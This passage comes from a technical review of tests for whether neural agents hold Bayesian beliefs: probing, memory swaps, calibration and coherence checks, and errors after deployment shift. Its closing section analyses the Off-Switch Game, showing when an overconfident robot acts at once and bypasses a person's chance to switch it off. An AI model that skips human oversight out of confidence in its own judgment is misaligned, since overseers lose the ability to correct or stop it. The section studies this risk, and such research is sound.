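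The regression could recover this belief only from all the layers together. A transformer's final layer can drop information that is irrelevant to the next symbol, because the transformer will read the sequence again at the next step. A recurrent network reads each symbol only once, so the best possible recurrent predictor must keep everything that bears on the future in its memory state. Shai and colleagues cite a 2024 hackathon report by K. Pepper, *RNNs represent belief state geometry in their hidden states*, as confirming that recurrent networks trained on these processes have the same geometry.

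Training on reward can require much less. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct guess of the next Mess3 symbol. With the probabilities above, it can do no better than repeat the latest symbol. Even after a long run of Bs, a single A makes A the best guess, by a small margin. An agent that remembered only the latest symbol would therefore be optimal. It would earn no more by distinguishing a probability of 0.422 from one of 0.373, whereas log loss would penalize confusing the two. The geometry is thus good evidence that a network can learn beliefs when its training signal requires them, but training on reward may not require them.

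### Attention as a parallel Bayesian update

The Bayes filter works one step at a time, whereas attention handles all the earlier positions at once and adds up what it collects from them. Piotrowski and colleagues asked how a transformer with a single attention layer could still arrive at the correct belief. They proposed that attention computes a constrained version of the update:

belief now ≈ π + Σₛ [P(state now | symbol at step s) − π]

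Here π is the belief before any symbols, and each bracket is the correction to π from one symbol taken alone. A correction shrinks as its symbol gets older, because the process may have changed state since then. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a correction from n steps ago keeps a fraction (1 − 3x)ⁿ of its size, which is 0.55ⁿ in the example.

| Symbols so far | Exact belief in A | Constrained sum for A |
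|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| B, A | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| endless run of A | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots on long runs because it adds each correction as if the other symbols had never appeared. In the exact filter, a fourth A changes the belief little because the first three have already raised it.

The trained networks closely matched this account. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell off at the predicted rate. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the corners of a triangle, with one corner for each symbol. After the attention layer, the activations formed the fractal that the constrained formula predicts, and the MLP then transformed this into the exact fractal. The match was closest when each state emitted its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time.

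The theory also predicted when a single attention head would fail. If x is 0.4, the process leaves its state 80% of the time, so an A one step ago is evidence against A now. The factor 1 − 3x is then −0.2, and the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this pattern. Transformers with one head performed worse in such cases, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This result is stronger evidence of Bayesian computation than successful decoding, because the theory explains the weights the network learned and not only what a probe can recover.

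Recurrent networks can apply the filter step by step, so they do not need the constrained sum, and we should not expect to find it in their memory. But the constrained sum does show that a network can reach nearly correct beliefs without ever computing one belief from the previous one. Accurate beliefs alone therefore do not establish that an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Cards, planted variables and ordinary text

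These processes have only a handful of states and symbols. Poker has far more, and in *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2's design on more than two million simulated six-player hands. From the model's activations, a small neural network could identify the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 98% of the time, and a linear probe could do so about 80% of the time. But the visible cards determine the rank, so this does not test whether the model represents uncertainty. The probe also estimated the player's chance of winning when the opponents' cards were hidden. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, which accounts for about a third of the variance. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the model held a belief about the opponents' cards, because many different beliefs imply the same chance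 of winning.

A controlled test in realistic text needs a variable whose correct posterior the researcher can calculate. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created one by pushing a language model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions at every token it wrote. The direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text, without giving it the directions. An ideal observer, given the ring and the writing model's probabilities, computed the exact posterior.

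| | R² of decoded belief | Accuracy in naming the active direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ring text | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Trained on text with jumps to any direction | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Exact posterior | – | 0.762 |

Guessing would be right one time in eight, so the network had learned a good deal about a variable that is never named in the text. The second row is a control that was exposed to the same eight directions but could not have learned the ring. Its high score shows that most of the result comes from recognising each direction's effect on the text and accumulating that evidence. Knowledge of the ring accounts for only about 0.08 of the R². As expected, this advantage disappeared before the first switch in each document, when the ring provides no information.

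The network's activations also reflected the ring's order. Jerpelea averaged them for each direction, using only text before the first switch so that traces of a previous direction could not interfere. A circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both this control and one trained on unaltered text, the correct order fitted no better than a typical one.

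Researchers don't know in advance which variables to look for in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. The search found 13 promising groups, including one that seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person.

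Such shapes can easily be false positives. Several features that each respond to a different kind of text can together fill a triangle, even though the model is not combining them into a probability distribution. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. As a check, the study tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three groups assembled from random features did. (A caption in the paper mentions one random group passing, but the table under it shows none.)

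The contrast is weak because there were only three random groups. If five of the 16 groups passed purely by chance, all three random ones would fail about 29% of the time. Passing is also not proof of a belief, because a position that combines several features could outperform a single feature just by containing more information. When Levinson pushed the model's activations towards particular corners, the grammatical-person group had the largest effect on the text, with a score of 0.419, but the best random group scored 0.358, more than most of the others. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and does not consider the belief interpretation confirmed.

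### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Researchers can try to train beliefs into a language model instead of searching for them. In a task by Qiu and colleagues, the model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, and after each round it learns which flight the user preferred. The model has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights the user actually preferred.

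In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined both copies of Gemma-2 9B. They fitted probes for each part of Bayes' rule: the belief before the last choice (the prior), the change the latest evidence caused (standing in for the likelihood), and the belief afterwards (the posterior). They also decoded the policy, the probability of recommending each flight.

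| Measure | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Prior: KL divergence from the correct one | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood: correlation with the correct change in belief | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Posterior: KL divergence from the correct one | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Decoded policy: agreement with the assistant | 0.87 | 0.71 |
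| Accuracy after inserting a different belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when an exact formula uses the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The insertion test provides evidence on whether the model uses the belief. The researchers mixed in activations typical of, for example, a user who strongly prefers cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the new belief implied a different one. The Bayes-trained model did this fairly well, while the other model was close to chance. Random activations of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers, a probe could still decode the belief, but inserting a new one had no effect, so decoding alone would have wrongly suggested that the model used the belief there.

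The last row of the table distinguishes poor beliefs from poor use of them. Feeding the Bayes-trained model's decoded beliefs into the exact decision formula raised agreement only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already using its beliefs about as well as their quality allowed. For the other model, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so it had information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

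Models learn less from true answers than from a Bayesian assistant's guesses, probably because the assistant has already averaged out the noise in users' choices. A single true choice is a noisy sample of what users with the same history prefer, and in the first round it reflects preferences that no one could have inferred. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that enough training on true choices would also lead to Bayesian predictions.

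These models learned from a teacher that had done the inference for them, so the study provides little evidence about whether reward alone would produce the same beliefs. Its insertion test would be useful for recurrent agents. Changing one position in one layer of the language model had no effect, so the researchers had to alter 33 positions across eight layers. In a recurrent agent, everything from the past passes through the memory state, so researchers would only need to intervene there.

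### Agents that overlook what they have read

A language-model agent can fail to act on evidence that is still available to it. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) gave the Tiger problem to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Given only the latest growl, it opened a door at once in all 40 episodes, although one growl does not justify the risk, and found the treasure in 32. Asking the model to maintain a belief in words did not change its behaviour. When a separate program supplied the exact posterior, GPT-4o listened another 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 episodes. The improvement in success rate is uncertain, since the same set-up succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes in a further run, but GPT-4o again listened more than once on average before opening a door. The program changed only the form of the evidence, because the growl and its 85% accuracy already determine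 the posterior.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator. An agent might read that there is a knife on the counter and then go looking for a knife. They collected 100 such cases from agents fine-tuned on example solutions and agents trained with reinforcement learning. To measure an agent's belief, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether an object was in a certain place, and measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". They then subtracted its preference when given the same question without any history.

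Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After it acted, but before it saw the result, it had a strong and wrong expectation. The observation then moved the belief slightly in the right direction, but not enough to correct it. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. It occurred in both kinds of agent, so reinforcement learning had not removed it.

A Bayesian agent also keeps a strong belief when the new evidence is weak, but in these cases the evidence was strong because the text stated the fact outright. If an agent gives a 1% chance to the knife being on the counter and then receives a report that it is there, from a source that is right 99.9% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 91%. The agents updated much less than the evidence justified. The researchers selected these cases for this kind of failure, so the cases do not show how often it happens.

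Adding a description of the true situation to the history made the agents' answers correct and markedly raised their success rates. The researchers then trained agents to write down what they expected, compare it with what they observed, and state a revised belief before acting. For a three-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, this raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%, and on simulated science tasks from 52.8% to 70.8%. Having the agent only repeat the latest observation before forming its belief helped less, which suggests that the comparison with its expectation matters.

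A correct belief does not guarantee a sensible action either. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a grid maze that it could see in full, so it had nothing to infer about its situation. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to walk through it. The model's preferred action changed 682 times as it reasoned, but the correctness of its reports about the maze changed with it only 14 times. Adding a sentence that endorsed the second-best action usually switched the model's choice, whereas pushing its activations in a direction associated with another action worked no better than a random push.

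Kuo and colleagues' reward-only agent had a similar problem using the oracle's answer. If the failure happens earlier, when the observation should enter memory, a recurrent agent has more difficulty recovering. It has to see the knife again, whereas a language-model agent that overlooks the knife can still find it by rereading the text.

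## What each test can and cannot show

Experiments on recurrent agents have mainly used five kinds of test. Alver and Precup compared the behaviour of two agents, Lambrechts and colleagues measured mutual information between memory and belief, and Mikulik and colleagues used state-machine simulation. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* decoded beliefs and timed how long the memory took to settle, to study its dynamics. The table compares these tests against the four claims: that the agent acts like a Bayes-optimal one, that its memory contains the belief, that the memory changes as the belief changes, and that the actions depend on the belief in memory.

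| Test | Behaviour claim | Content claim | Update claim | Use claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching behaviour | Direct test | Shows only that the memory keeps the distinctions good actions need | No evidence | No evidence |
| Decoding | No evidence | Good evidence if the decoder is simple and does much worse on untrained networks | Weak evidence, if the decoded belief stays accurate from step to step | No evidence |
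| Mutual information | No evidence | Gives a total in bits, whatever the format | No evidence | No evidence |
| State-machine simulation | Partial test, through the outputs | Good evidence, with the same controls as decoding | Good evidence if it works in both directions | Partial test, when a memory rebuilt from the belief gives the right output |
| Dynamics | No evidence | Weak evidence | Tests part of the update, such as its timing or direction | No evidence unless the researchers alter the memory |

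Simulation can show the most because, in one direction, it replaces the network's memory with one rebuilt from the belief. But Mikulik and colleagues took the output of each rebuilt state separately and did not continue running the network from it, so their test would have missed errors that appear only after further observations.

### Changing the memory

The basic way to test the use claim is an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this as running a model on one input while setting some of its variables to the values they would have had on another input. For a recurrent agent, this can mean replacing its memory state with the one from a different history.

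If two histories lead to the same belief, swapping their memory states should not affect the agent's actions, either immediately or after any later observations. The optimal Tiger counter passes this test. The leaky memory fails it when the histories are left-right and right-left, but the swap changes the agent's actions only after two more growls from the left, so the experimenter has to keep running the agent after the swap.

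The other test is to shift the decoded belief and check whether the agent's actions change as the Bayesian policy requires. Shifting a Tiger agent's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85 should not change its next action, because listening is the best action at both values. But after one more growl from the left, the agent should open the right-hand door, which it would not have done without the shift. Swapping memories between histories that lead to different beliefs is easier but gives weaker evidence, because an agent that stored its raw history would also act on the new memory.

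No published study appears to have run either the same-belief swap or the belief shift on a recurrent agent trained on reward, using the exact posterior as the standard, though several come close.

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used reward to train agents that act on their most recent steps and a short summary of everything earlier. The network rewrites this summary every 32 steps. In one task, the agent searches a dark room for a hidden key and a door over repeated attempts. When the researchers gave it the summary from a different room, it tended to start its next attempt by going to where the key had been in that room. In a card-counting task, an agent given the summary from another deck gave answers that followed that deck's counts until the next rewrite. The agent's actions depend on what the summary contains, as they did when Li and colleagues transplanted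 memories in their mazes. But neither test involves a probability between 0 and 1, because a card count is certain and so is the place of a key that the agent has already found. Summaries from unfinished searches would be more informative, because an agent that received one should search the squares that the other agent had not yet visited.

Other transplants are harder to interpret. In *MemJev* (2026), replacing a model's recurrent state with one from another episode of the same task lowered its success rate to 36.6%. The model evidently relies on its memory, but replacing almost any useful memory would lower success. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), a second agent navigated more efficiently when it started with a trained agent's memory. The second agent had learned to use such memories, so the experiment is more like training a decoder than testing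 what the first agent used.

How the actions change also matters. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested robot policies that keep a bank of past observations. In one task, a robot had to return a block to the tray it came from, with both trays now empty. The researchers created pairs of histories that ended in the same present situation and gave the robot each memory in turn. Its movements differed in all 64 pairs, but it headed for the right tray only 73% of the time. It chose correctly with both memories on all three repeats in only 20 pairs. In a block-swapping task, the memory changed the robot's movements in all 24 pairs but never changed its choice of tray.

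Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that resembles a same-belief swap. The robot reached the same situation by one of two detours, and which detour it took should not have affected its choices. Its choices were right 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other. This control is a good model for a test on recurrent agents, although the correct belief was certain here too.

The experiment that comes closest to shifting a recurrent network's belief is in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025). Its 40 networks chose repeatedly between two options, which paid off 70% and 30% of the time until the odds switched without warning. In each network, the researchers found a direction of activity that tracked the probability of a switch, and pushed the activity along it just before a choice. Pushing it down delayed the network's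 change of option, and pushing it up on earlier trials made the change happen sooner. Stronger pushes had larger effects, and pushes in random directions had significantly weaker ones. However, the networks were trained to imitate choices based on a Bayesian model, not to earn reward. The study also did not test whether a push of a given size moved the change by as many trials as Bayes' rule implies.

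To judge the size of an intervention's effect, researchers need to know what the agent should have done. If they cannot calculate the Bayesian policy, they can use the standard in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which compares a model's choices after an intervention with its choices when the new belief is true. Steering language models' beliefs about an opponent brought their strategies closer to this standard in only about 70% of trials.

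### Choosing what to change

A belief shift can fail because the agent does not use its belief, or because the researchers pushed its activations in the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports a clear case of the second problem in the small transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on the Mess3 process. An ordinary linear regression decoded the belief almost perfectly, but pushing the activations along the directions it found barely changed the network's predictions. Pushing along the directions found by a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, changed the predictions mostly as the exact belief implies, even though that regression's decoding error was about 40 times as large.

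The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. For each principal component of the activity, the weight is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the size of the penalty and n the number of samples. Suppose the network uses a component with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief. Another component is nearly silent, with a variance of 10⁻⁸ and a covariance of 10⁻⁶. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.1 and 100, so the regression relies mostly on the silent component, which has no effect on the output. If λ/n is 0.001, the first weight stays at about 0.1 and the second falls to about 0.001.

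Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting probes with several penalties and keeping the one whose interventions work best. Researchers who do this should score the chosen probe on histories they didn't use to choose it, or the result will look better than it is. Decoding from and intervening on the same few dimensions also helps, because it makes the decoding and intervention scores directly comparable. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this with eight dimensions.

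Timing can cause mistakes as well. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes between the prediction a network should make from a belief about the present state and the prediction it should make one step later. In the dynamic Tiger problem with growls that are 80% accurate, an agent that is certain the tiger is on the left should expect the next growl from the left with probability 0.8 if the tiger cannot move before the growl, and 0.74 if it can. A researcher who used the wrong probability would find an error in a perfect agent.

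### Calibration of the decoded belief

Decoding studies often report R² or squared error, which can hide the errors that matter for decisions. For example, decoding a belief of 0.85 as 0.95 gives a squared error of 0.01, the same as decoding 0.5 as 0.6. But with one step left in the Tiger problem, the first error changes the best action from listening to opening a door, while the second leaves it at listening. The KL divergence of the decoded belief from the exact one distinguishes the two errors, at 0.070 for the first and 0.020 for the second.

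If the exact belief is unavailable but the true state is known, researchers can use the log score, the average log-probability that the decoded belief gives to the true state. Its expected shortfall from the best possible score is the same KL divergence. In the example, the average log loss (the negative of the log score) is 0.493, compared with a best possible loss of 0.423. A reliability curve shows whether the decoded beliefs are overconfident or underconfident. Researchers group moments with similar decoded probabilities and plot how often the state was true in each group. If the decoded probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.95, but the tiger is there in only 85% of those moments, the decoded belief is overconfident.

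An agent can have a perfect reliability curve and still hold incorrect beliefs. Suppose an agent remembers only the latest growl and gives that side a probability of 0.85. It is perfectly calibrated because the latest growl is right 85% of the time. But after two growls from the left, the correct probability for the left is 0.970, and the agent still gives 0.85. The log score and the KL divergence would both show this error.

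Another difficulty is that these measures apply to the memory and the decoder together. An agent might act as if its hearing were 95% accurate when it is really 85%. If its memory is a count of growls, a decoder fitted to the true states would translate a lead of one growl into a probability of 0.85. The decoded belief would be well calibrated even though the agent's choices were overconfident. One way to look for such a gap is to feed the decoded belief into the exact decision rule and compare the result with the agent's own choices, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with language models.

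### Coherence

A Bayesian agent cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction when the environment state is fixed. If it expected to be more confident after the next observation, it should be more confident already. This follows from the Bayes filter. Averaging the next belief over all the possible observations gives

Σₒ Pr(o) b′(s) = Σₒ O(o | s) b(s) = b(s)

because the probabilities of the observations in any state add up to one. Take a Tiger agent with a belief of 0.85. The next growl comes from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, which raises the belief to 0.970. It comes from the right with probability 0.255, which lowers the belief to 0.5. The average is 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85.

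A Bayesian agent's current belief should not predict whether its next belief will be higher or lower on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for this property by measuring how well a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change. The test requires the agent's beliefs over many episodes, but no exact posterior.

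The following table applies it to four Tiger agents after one growl from the left, with a real accuracy of 85%.

| Agent | Belief now | Average belief after the next growl |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Assumes 95% accuracy | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Assumes 70% accuracy | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Remembers only the latest growl | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The overconfident agent's belief falls on average and the underconfident agent's rises, so both fail this test. The agent that remembers only the latest growl also fails, although its reliability curve was perfect. But an agent that ignored every second growl would pass both tests, and so would one that never moved from 0.5. Only comparing their beliefs with the exact posterior, or their log scores with the best possible score, would show that these two agents don't follow Bayes' rule.

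The averages in the table use the real frequencies of the growls. An agent that assumes 95% accuracy would be coherent by its own model, in which the next growl comes from the left 90.5% of the time. Researchers therefore have to average over real episodes, not the agent's own predictions, to detect a wrong sensor model. If the state can change, the average next belief should equal the result of the prediction step.

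A related test needs no decoder if the network outputs predictions. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) checks whether a model gives the same forecast for the next observation as for later ones when all come from the same source. After two heads and one tail, the Bayesian coin predictor gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the next toss. Its forecast for the toss after that is also 3/5 (3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6). Agents trained only on reward don't make such forecasts, so the test has to use a decoded belief instead.

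### Why actions leave the belief open

Researchers who look only at an agent's actions, and not at its memory, can usually only narrow down what it believes. Suppose a Tiger agent has heard some growls and has one choice left, so that it should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure. If it uses the true growl accuracy of 85%, it opens a door when one side leads by two growls. An agent that assumed any accuracy between 75% and 90% would do the same, even though its belief at that point would be 0.91 if it assumed 76% and 0.98 if it assumed 89%.

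The agent's choices leave its prior uncertain too. When listening is 85% accurate, an agent that starts with a probability anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61 that the tiger is on the left makes the same choices as one that starts at 0.5. Errors can also cancel. An agent that assumed 95% accuracy but acted as if the tiger's penalty were 300 instead of 100 would still wait for a lead of two.

Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the step from beliefs to choices as many-to-one, meaning that different beliefs can lead to the same choice. In their language models, the error in the decoded belief did not significantly predict how far the model's choice probabilities were from the Bayesian ones. They caution that this does not make the belief irrelevant, because an accurate belief can still leave several options nearly equal. This many-to-one step also means that the same behaviour can fit either a full belief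 or the account by Leeftink and colleagues, in which memory holds only what the best action depends on.

Varying the stakes would narrow the range of beliefs that could explain the agent's choices. Researchers could train the agent with many different penalties for opening the tiger's door, stating the penalty at the start of each episode. After two growls from the left, an agent with a belief of 0.970 that the tiger is there should open the other door at penalties up to about 354, while one with a belief of 0.91 should do so only up to about 111. This test measures the agent's belief only if the agent weighs the stakes correctly.

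### Does extra memory disqualify an agent?

Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks probably kept details that the Bayesian agent discards. Whether such a network counts as Bayesian depends partly on what we use the term for.

There is a good case that an agent can update by Bayes' rule even if it stores more detail about its history than it needs. The rule determines which probabilities follow from the evidence, and a statistician who keeps all the raw data can apply it as well as one who keeps only the totals. If the agent acts on the correct posterior after every history, the extra details only take up memory.

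One argument against the claim that these agents update by Bayes' rule is that updating means computing a new belief from an old one. An agent that stores its history and works out a posterior whenever it needs one never does this. It may also have learned the right response to each familiar history separately, in which case it would not succeed on unfamiliar ones. Kuo and colleagues count two representations as equivalent only if each can simulate the other, and a memory with additional details fails that standard.

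The second argument is strong against an agent that has merely memorized its responses, but it is too strict as a general rule. The additional details in an agent's memory matter only if they can affect what it does, which the same-belief swap can test directly. If the swap leaves the agent's actions unchanged on every continuation the researchers try, including unfamiliar ones, it is reasonable to call the agent Bayesian despite those details. By that standard, the leaky Tiger agent is not Bayesian.

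### A sequence of tests

A full test could conveniently start with Kuo and colleagues' Tiger agents, since the exact belief is a single probability. The changes should be to the recurrent layer, because altering the bottleneck would affect only the current action.

1. Choose a task with a computable posterior, in which the belief takes many values between 0 and 1 and different beliefs call for different actions. Include histories that contain the same evidence in different orders.
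2. Compare the agent's returns and actions with those of the Bayesian agent. Concentrate on histories where simpler rules, such as a leaky average or the latest observation alone, would lead to different actions. If the agent fails here, the later steps can still locate the fault.
3. Fit simple decoders to the trained network and to untrained ones. Report the KL divergence, log score and reliability curve on new histories.
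4. Check the update. Decoding the memory after an observation should give the same belief as decoding it before the observation and applying the Bayes filter. Check coherence over the same episodes.
5. Swap memory states between histories with the same belief, then give both agents identical observations for the rest of the episode. Their action probabilities should stay equal.
6. Shift the decoded belief by several different amounts, using a probe chosen on other histories. The actions should change when the Bayesian policy's would, and only then. Push the memory equally far in random directions as a control.
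7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on longer episodes and on histories produced by random actions, without refitting the decoder. An agent that passed only on familiar histories may have learned its responses one by one.

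## What wrong uncertainty means for safety

An agent can pass all of these tests in training and still hold wrong beliefs after deployment. A recurrent agent learns its prior, transition probabilities and sensor model from its training tasks. If the world differs from those tasks, the agent may take risks it would have avoided with a correct belief.

### How a learned filter goes wrong

The training distribution acts as the agent's prior. Suppose the tiger was behind the left door in 90% of training episodes, but in deployment it is behind either door equally often. After one growl from the left, a perfectly trained agent assigns a probability of 0.981 to the tiger being on the left. If only one step remains, it opens the right-hand door, which has an expected reward of 7.9 under this belief. The correct probability is 0.85, and the real expected reward is −6.5. Further growls gradually correct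 the error, because the prior enters the odds only once.

There is some direct evidence of overconfidence in recurrent agents. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) adds an estimate of uncertainty to agents with an ordinary recurrent memory, without retraining them. The estimates were overconfident under several assumptions about how the memory relates to the task. Some of the overconfidence may come from the added estimate rather than the agent, just as a decoder can be better or worse calibrated than the agent it reads.

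A changed sensor is usually worse than a wrong prior, because the agent misjudges every new observation and the errors add up. Lossy memory can also cause overconfidence. For example, if a growl sometimes echoes and the agent has forgotten what it needs to recognise the echo, it counts the growl twice and assigns a probability of 0.970 instead of 0.85.

Other histories never came up in training, so nothing has fitted the network's response to them. A change of sensor makes these histories more common. When growls are 85% accurate, only about one in 930 runs of ten growls passes without either side gaining a lead of two. At 70% accuracy, about one in 77 does.

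An agent can mislead itself by treating its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a network learns from records to predict the expert's choices and their results. The network doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5. If it has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random according to those probabilities. But the chosen box always held the prize in its training data, so it then predicts the prize with certainty, when the correct probability is still 0.5.

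The two ways of updating differ by one factor. If θ is the location of the prize, a the action and o the observation, then

treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

treating it as the agent's own choice: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) belongs in the belief update only if whoever chose the action knew something about θ. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a network that treats its own actions as the expert's would be 90% sure that a box it had picked at random was the right one.

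Agents trained on reward from their own actions should not learn this error. In their training episodes, a randomly chosen box holds the prize half of the time, so the data already reflect the correct probability. Ortega and colleagues also note that standard control and reinforcement learning use the correct formula. The error is a risk for agents trained to imitate experts who could see more than the agents can. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can avoid it with counterfactual error signals, which compare the network's action with what the expert would have done in its place.

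### A Tiger agent with a worse sensor

Suppose a Tiger agent learned the optimal policy when its hearing was 85% accurate, which is to open a door once one side leads by two growls. Its hearing accuracy then drops to 70%. Each growl should now multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but the agent still acts as if it multiplied them by 5.7.

| Lead for the left | Belief the agent acts on | Correct belief | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door, by the agent's belief | Real expected reward |
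|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.700 | −6.5 | −23.0 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.845 | +6.7 | −7.1 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.927 | +9.4 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.967 | +9.9 | +6.4 |

The agent opens the door at a lead of two, where its expected loss is 7.1 because it now finds the tiger 15.5% of the time instead of 3.0%. If the game goes on indefinitely without discounting, its average reward per step falls from 1.08 to −2.36. Acting confidently on the evidence therefore leaves it worse off than listening forever and never opening a door, which would average −1. Kuo and colleagues tested the opposite mistake by raising the accuracy from 70% to 80%. In that case, the agent loses only 1 for each unnecessary growl it waits for.

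The growls contain evidence of the problem. While the tiger stays put, two growls in a row differ 25.5% of the time at 85% accuracy and 42% of the time at 70%. But the agent's five-position counter has no room to record these differences, and the controller with a fixed Kalman gain had the same difficulty.

Training on a range of sensors would give the agent a reason to keep such a record. If half of the training episodes had each accuracy, the correct belief after two matching growls would be 0.915, and opening a door would be worth only 0.7. The agent would do better to listen again if it had time. But this training helps only with sensors inside the range it covered, and 0.915 is still too high for an agent whose hearing stays at 70% accuracy.

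### Uncertainty about what people want

The hidden part of the environment state can also be a person's preferences. In most problems, an agent can ignore uncertainty about its reward and maximize the average over the possibilities. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is valid only if the agent can't learn more about the reward. A person who reaches for the off switch gives the agent such information.

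In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U and the robot does not, although the robot wants whatever the person wants. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting is

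Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average under the robot's belief. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the first term becomes the average of max(U, 0). In that case Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

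Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −10.

| Robot's belief | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for +1, 20% for −10 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 99% for +1, 1% for −10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The original game has no penalty for asking, and adding even a small one can remove a confident robot's reason to defer. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.2, a robot that is 99% sure expects 0.89 from acting and 0.79 from asking, so it acts. If the evidence justifies only 80% confidence, the correct expected payoffs are −1.2 for acting and 0.6 for asking. The robot makes the same mistake as the Tiger agent, but it also removes the person's chance to prevent it.

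People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who mostly errs when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more errors. With β = 1, the person allows the +1 action 73% of the time and almost never allows the −10 action. The less certain robot still gains 0.58 by deferring. The robot that is 99% sure loses 0.17, because the person would veto good actions more often than prevent bad ones, and so it bypasses the person even if asking is free.

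For a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those overrulings were random. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the person's decision responds more strongly to the action's value. A designer could make a robot safer by making it very unsure, but it would then get little done. In the simulations, the robot was most valuable when the variance of its belief equalled that of the correct posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

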